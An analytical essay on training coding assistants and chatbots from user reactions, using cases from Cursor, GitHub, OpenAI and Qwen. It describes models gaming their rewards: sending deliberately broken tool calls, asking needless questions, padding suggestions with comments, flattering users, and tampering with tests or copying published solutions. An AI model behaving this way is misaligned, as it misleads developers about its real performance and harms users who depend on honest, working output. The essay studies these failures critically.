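### How Composer avoided penalties

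Jackson and colleagues train Composer on how users respond to its work. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turn these responses into rewards and adjust the weights. They then run the new version through tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, and release it if they find no significant decline. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version they are updating. They warn that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. Even with fresh data, the reward is so noisy that they need large batches to see progress.

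In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give margins of error or the length of time an edit had to last to be counted. The shorter wait may also have made some users less dissatisfied.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad reward during training. One was to deliberately send an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail at the task, which worked because the team originally discarded any example containing such a call.

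Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds with probability *p*. A valid call then has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, while a broken call is discarded and earns nothing, so the broken call earns more on average whenever *p* is below 50%. Training can't directly reinforce discarded calls, but they probably became more common in the same way as Tab's silences, by gaining probability that penalised actions lost.

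The team fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If the penalty for a broken call were 0.5, Composer would still earn a higher average reward by sending one whenever its chance of success was below 25%. If the penalty were the same as for a failure, attempting the task would earn more on average whenever there was some chance of success.

Composer also began to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and without a correction Composer would have made far fewer edits. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, but they don't describe the quirk or the change.

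A reward with no penalty for asking questions would have this effect. Suppose users keep 70% of edits that Composer makes immediately, 80% after one question, 85% after two and 86% after three. If a kept edit scores 1 and a rejected one −1, the average rewards are 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.72. Composer gains by asking each question, even though the third raises the share of kept edits by only one percentage point. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the average rewards become 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.57, and Composer would stop after two.

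In both cases, Composer avoided a penalty by producing nothing the reward could count against it. The simulated booking agent did much the same by talking users out of booking. Developers can look for this by tracking how often an agent makes an edit, asks a question or sends an invalid call, and how users rate the work it completes.

The share of edits that users keep is also hard to interpret without knowing how many edits the agent made. Suppose an agent edits code for 1,000 requests, and users keep 90% of the edits for 700 easy requests and 50% for 300 risky ones, or 78% overall. If the agent asks a question instead of editing the code for 60 of the risky requests, the share rises to 79.8%. That is a relative gain of 2.3%, about the same as Cursor's, with no improvement in the code. Cursor's gain may well have a better explanation, but the post doesn't report how many edits each version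 made in the test.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can game any step between the user's action and the reward. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be noticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt alerts developers to a flaw.

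This is true of cheating that users notice, provided the pipeline records their reaction as negative. For example, a programmer may notice and complain if an agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Composer's failures are weaker support for the argument. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but the team was discarding those examples, so their annoyance could not affect the reward. According to the post, monitoring rather than complaints revealed the drop in editing.

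The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model, but users can be wrong about what helps them. The experienced developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down, and people who believe that have little reason to send dissatisfied messages.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes coding models that passed automated tests by finding the published solution or tampering with the tests. After the team began filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring the actions in each run, the share of tasks solved by cheating across three benchmarks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team may have missed some cheating, but it caught the rest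 without relying on users. Cheating in a simulation also doesn't disrupt anyone's work, while Composer's users had to deal with its broken calls and needless questions.

### GitHub's short suggestions and long comments

GitHub warned that acceptance favours short suggestions, which it had learned from optimising the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It now also optimises for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep, among other measures.

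Counting kept characters has the opposite bias, favoring long suggestions. Suppose programmers accept and keep 60% of 20-character suggestions and 25% of 200-character ones. The short suggestions are accepted more often, but they add an average of 12 kept characters, compared with 50 for the long ones. The model can also add length without breaking the program by writing comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. If it adds a 100-character comment to the long suggestion and acceptance falls to 22%, the average still rises to 66.

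An early version of GitHub's completion model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote completions that were too long and had too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded with rules that penalise unnecessary comments. It says only that the reward covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, so one of those criteria, rather than a count of characters, may have caused the excess comments.

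GitHub reports that the finished model has a 12% higher acceptance rate than the earlier model and produces 20% more characters that programmers accept and keep. If both models showed the same number of suggestions, each accepted suggestion added about 7% more kept characters on average. The finished model also responds 35% faster, which could raise acceptance by itself, because programmers are less likely to have typed the code before the suggestion appears.

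GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a different approach to training the Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit. A large reasoning model provides the reward by grading suggestions against written criteria, which the team updates when it finds new kinds of unhelpful edit. GitHub uses user behaviour to help decide which version to release. The table gives the change from the previous version in each A/B test in 2025. The last column is a calculation that assumes the percentages are relative and the acceptance rate is per suggestion shown.

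| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

November brought the largest improvement in acceptance rate and April the smallest, but the order is reversed for total accepted suggestions. The later versions may still be better, since developers had complained of too many suggestions, and GitHub tested nearly 30 other candidates before it found one good enough to replace the May model. But other developers wanted the model to suggest edits more often. A company that relies on average acceptance rate can't satisfy both groups and will tend to favour people who prefer fewer interruptions.

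### The GPT-4o update

Unlike GitHub, which found its excess comments in an early version, OpenAI released a flawed update to everyone. The update, to ChatGPT's then-default model GPT-4o, finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

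OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, each with its own weight. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it generally did so.

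Changes that are safe separately can do harm together, and a team that tests each one separately will not see this. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.10 more than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward and another change each give the flattering answer 0.06 more. The frank answer still leads by 0.04 with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and training starts to favour flattery.

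OpenAI's checks on the combined model also failed to stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI now calls that decision wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try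 some models early.

The exact role of the thumbs reward is uncertain. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. But it also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of the company's model training, so it is unclear how much the April reward differed from earlier practice.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a firmer explanation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. However, it also reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The reward added in April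 therefore can't explain the March version's sycophancy.

Earlier training on user preferences may explain it. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, much of it based on unnamed sources. According to the report, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Before the model's release, heavy use of these choices brought little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but visitors to LM Arena, a public site for comparing two models' answers, liked the model far more than expected. OpenAI kept using the method in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

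The episode is also relevant to Cursor's claim about real users. In the A/B test, users' recorded reactions favoured the sycophantic model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the release, the most vocal users immediately complained about absurd flattery. Most users may have enjoyed the praise while a minority found it ridiculous. Users helped to expose the problem by complaining about the model as a whole, after ratings of individual responses had favoured it.

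### Users who come back

OpenAI said it would respond by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if the company measures satisfaction by return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees who said the version released in April had won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to keep conversations going. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but doesn't say what they showed for this update.

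OpenAI still treats return visits as a good sign. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product often means that it worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

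Counting returns instead of hours removes the reward for prolonging a visit but still rewards frequent visits, whatever their purpose. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day for a minute of reassurance about the same quarrel looks well served both by the little time they spend there and by their daily return. Complete help with a tax form may earn less reward, because the user may not come back until the following year.

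Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research that casts doubt on high use as a sign of benefit. OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use it more.

OpenAI released a less validating model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal report that Low reprints, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The company told the Journal that it had changed its training to stop user feedback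 from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and testing. These safeguards may work, but a target for daily users gives staff a reason to accept a version that brings people back.

### Learning from work that users rejected

The same paper from the Qwen Team provides better evidence that user reactions can improve an agent, because it measures success separately from approval. The team used 125,528 sessions between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each user message as a positive, negative or neutral verdict on the assistant's previous work. The model had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It also recorded whether the verdict was fair, because users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions.

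Of the messages after each session's opening request, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers usually moved on to the next request when the work was right, so a rule that counts only praise as success would have missed most of the good work.

An obvious way to use the negative labels is to leave rejected work out of the training data. The team tested this by training a model to imitate the logged work and varying the weight given to the rejected parts. The scores are averages over three software-repair benchmarks.

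| Weight on rejected work | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as other work) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (left out) | 37.2% |

Slightly reducing the weight of rejected work helped, but reducing it further made the model worse than ignoring the labels. *The Verification Horizon* explains that rejected work still contains useful material. This is plausible, since an engineer may reject twenty steps because of a mistake in one. But if that were the reason, leaving out rejected work completely should have produced the lowest score. Halving its weight did instead, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

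The team had more success with a form of KTO, the method that Williams and colleagues used with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This version treats each stretch of work separately and continues to imitate the neutral ones. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, rose from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8%, and the score on an internal benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The paper compares the best version from each method, so the scores may be somewhat higher than a typical training run would produce.

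SWE-bench checks whether the code works, not whether a user liked it, so the gain suggests that the engineers' reactions contained information about correctness. Senior engineers are also better able to spot a bad answer than most people who ask a chatbot for advice. The paper also claims that user feedback is relatively robust to gaming because people judge work by its actual usefulness. This experiment can't test that claim, because the team trained on old logs and the model could not influence the engineers whose reactions it learned from.

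### What the companies leave out

The mechanisms in these accounts are credible, partly because companies have little reason to invent embarrassing faults. But companies choose which faults to publish. OpenAI explained the April update after the public had noticed it, and Cursor and GitHub described problems they had solved in posts that also promote their products. A company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed, and it may not want to report one that raises revenue. The published cases therefore don't show how often proxies fail, and probably overrepresent obvious failures such as absurd praise or a sudden drop in edits.

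The accounts also lack the comparisons needed to establish a cause. OpenAI could measure the effect of the thumbs reward by retraining the April update without it, keeping everything else the same, and testing both versions for sycophancy. Neither of OpenAI's explanations includes such a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide details that OpenAI left out, but their sources could describe only what the company had looked at, and some may have taken sides in the dispute over the release.

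The companies withhold their reward functions too. OpenAI doesn't identify its primary reward or give any weights, and Cursor doesn't disclose how it stopped Composer from asking too many questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fix removed the incentive or only shifted it to another behavior. For example, if Cursor had added a small reward for making an edit, Composer might have learned to make trivial edits that nobody would reject. Its editing rate would have looked normal while it still avoided risky work.
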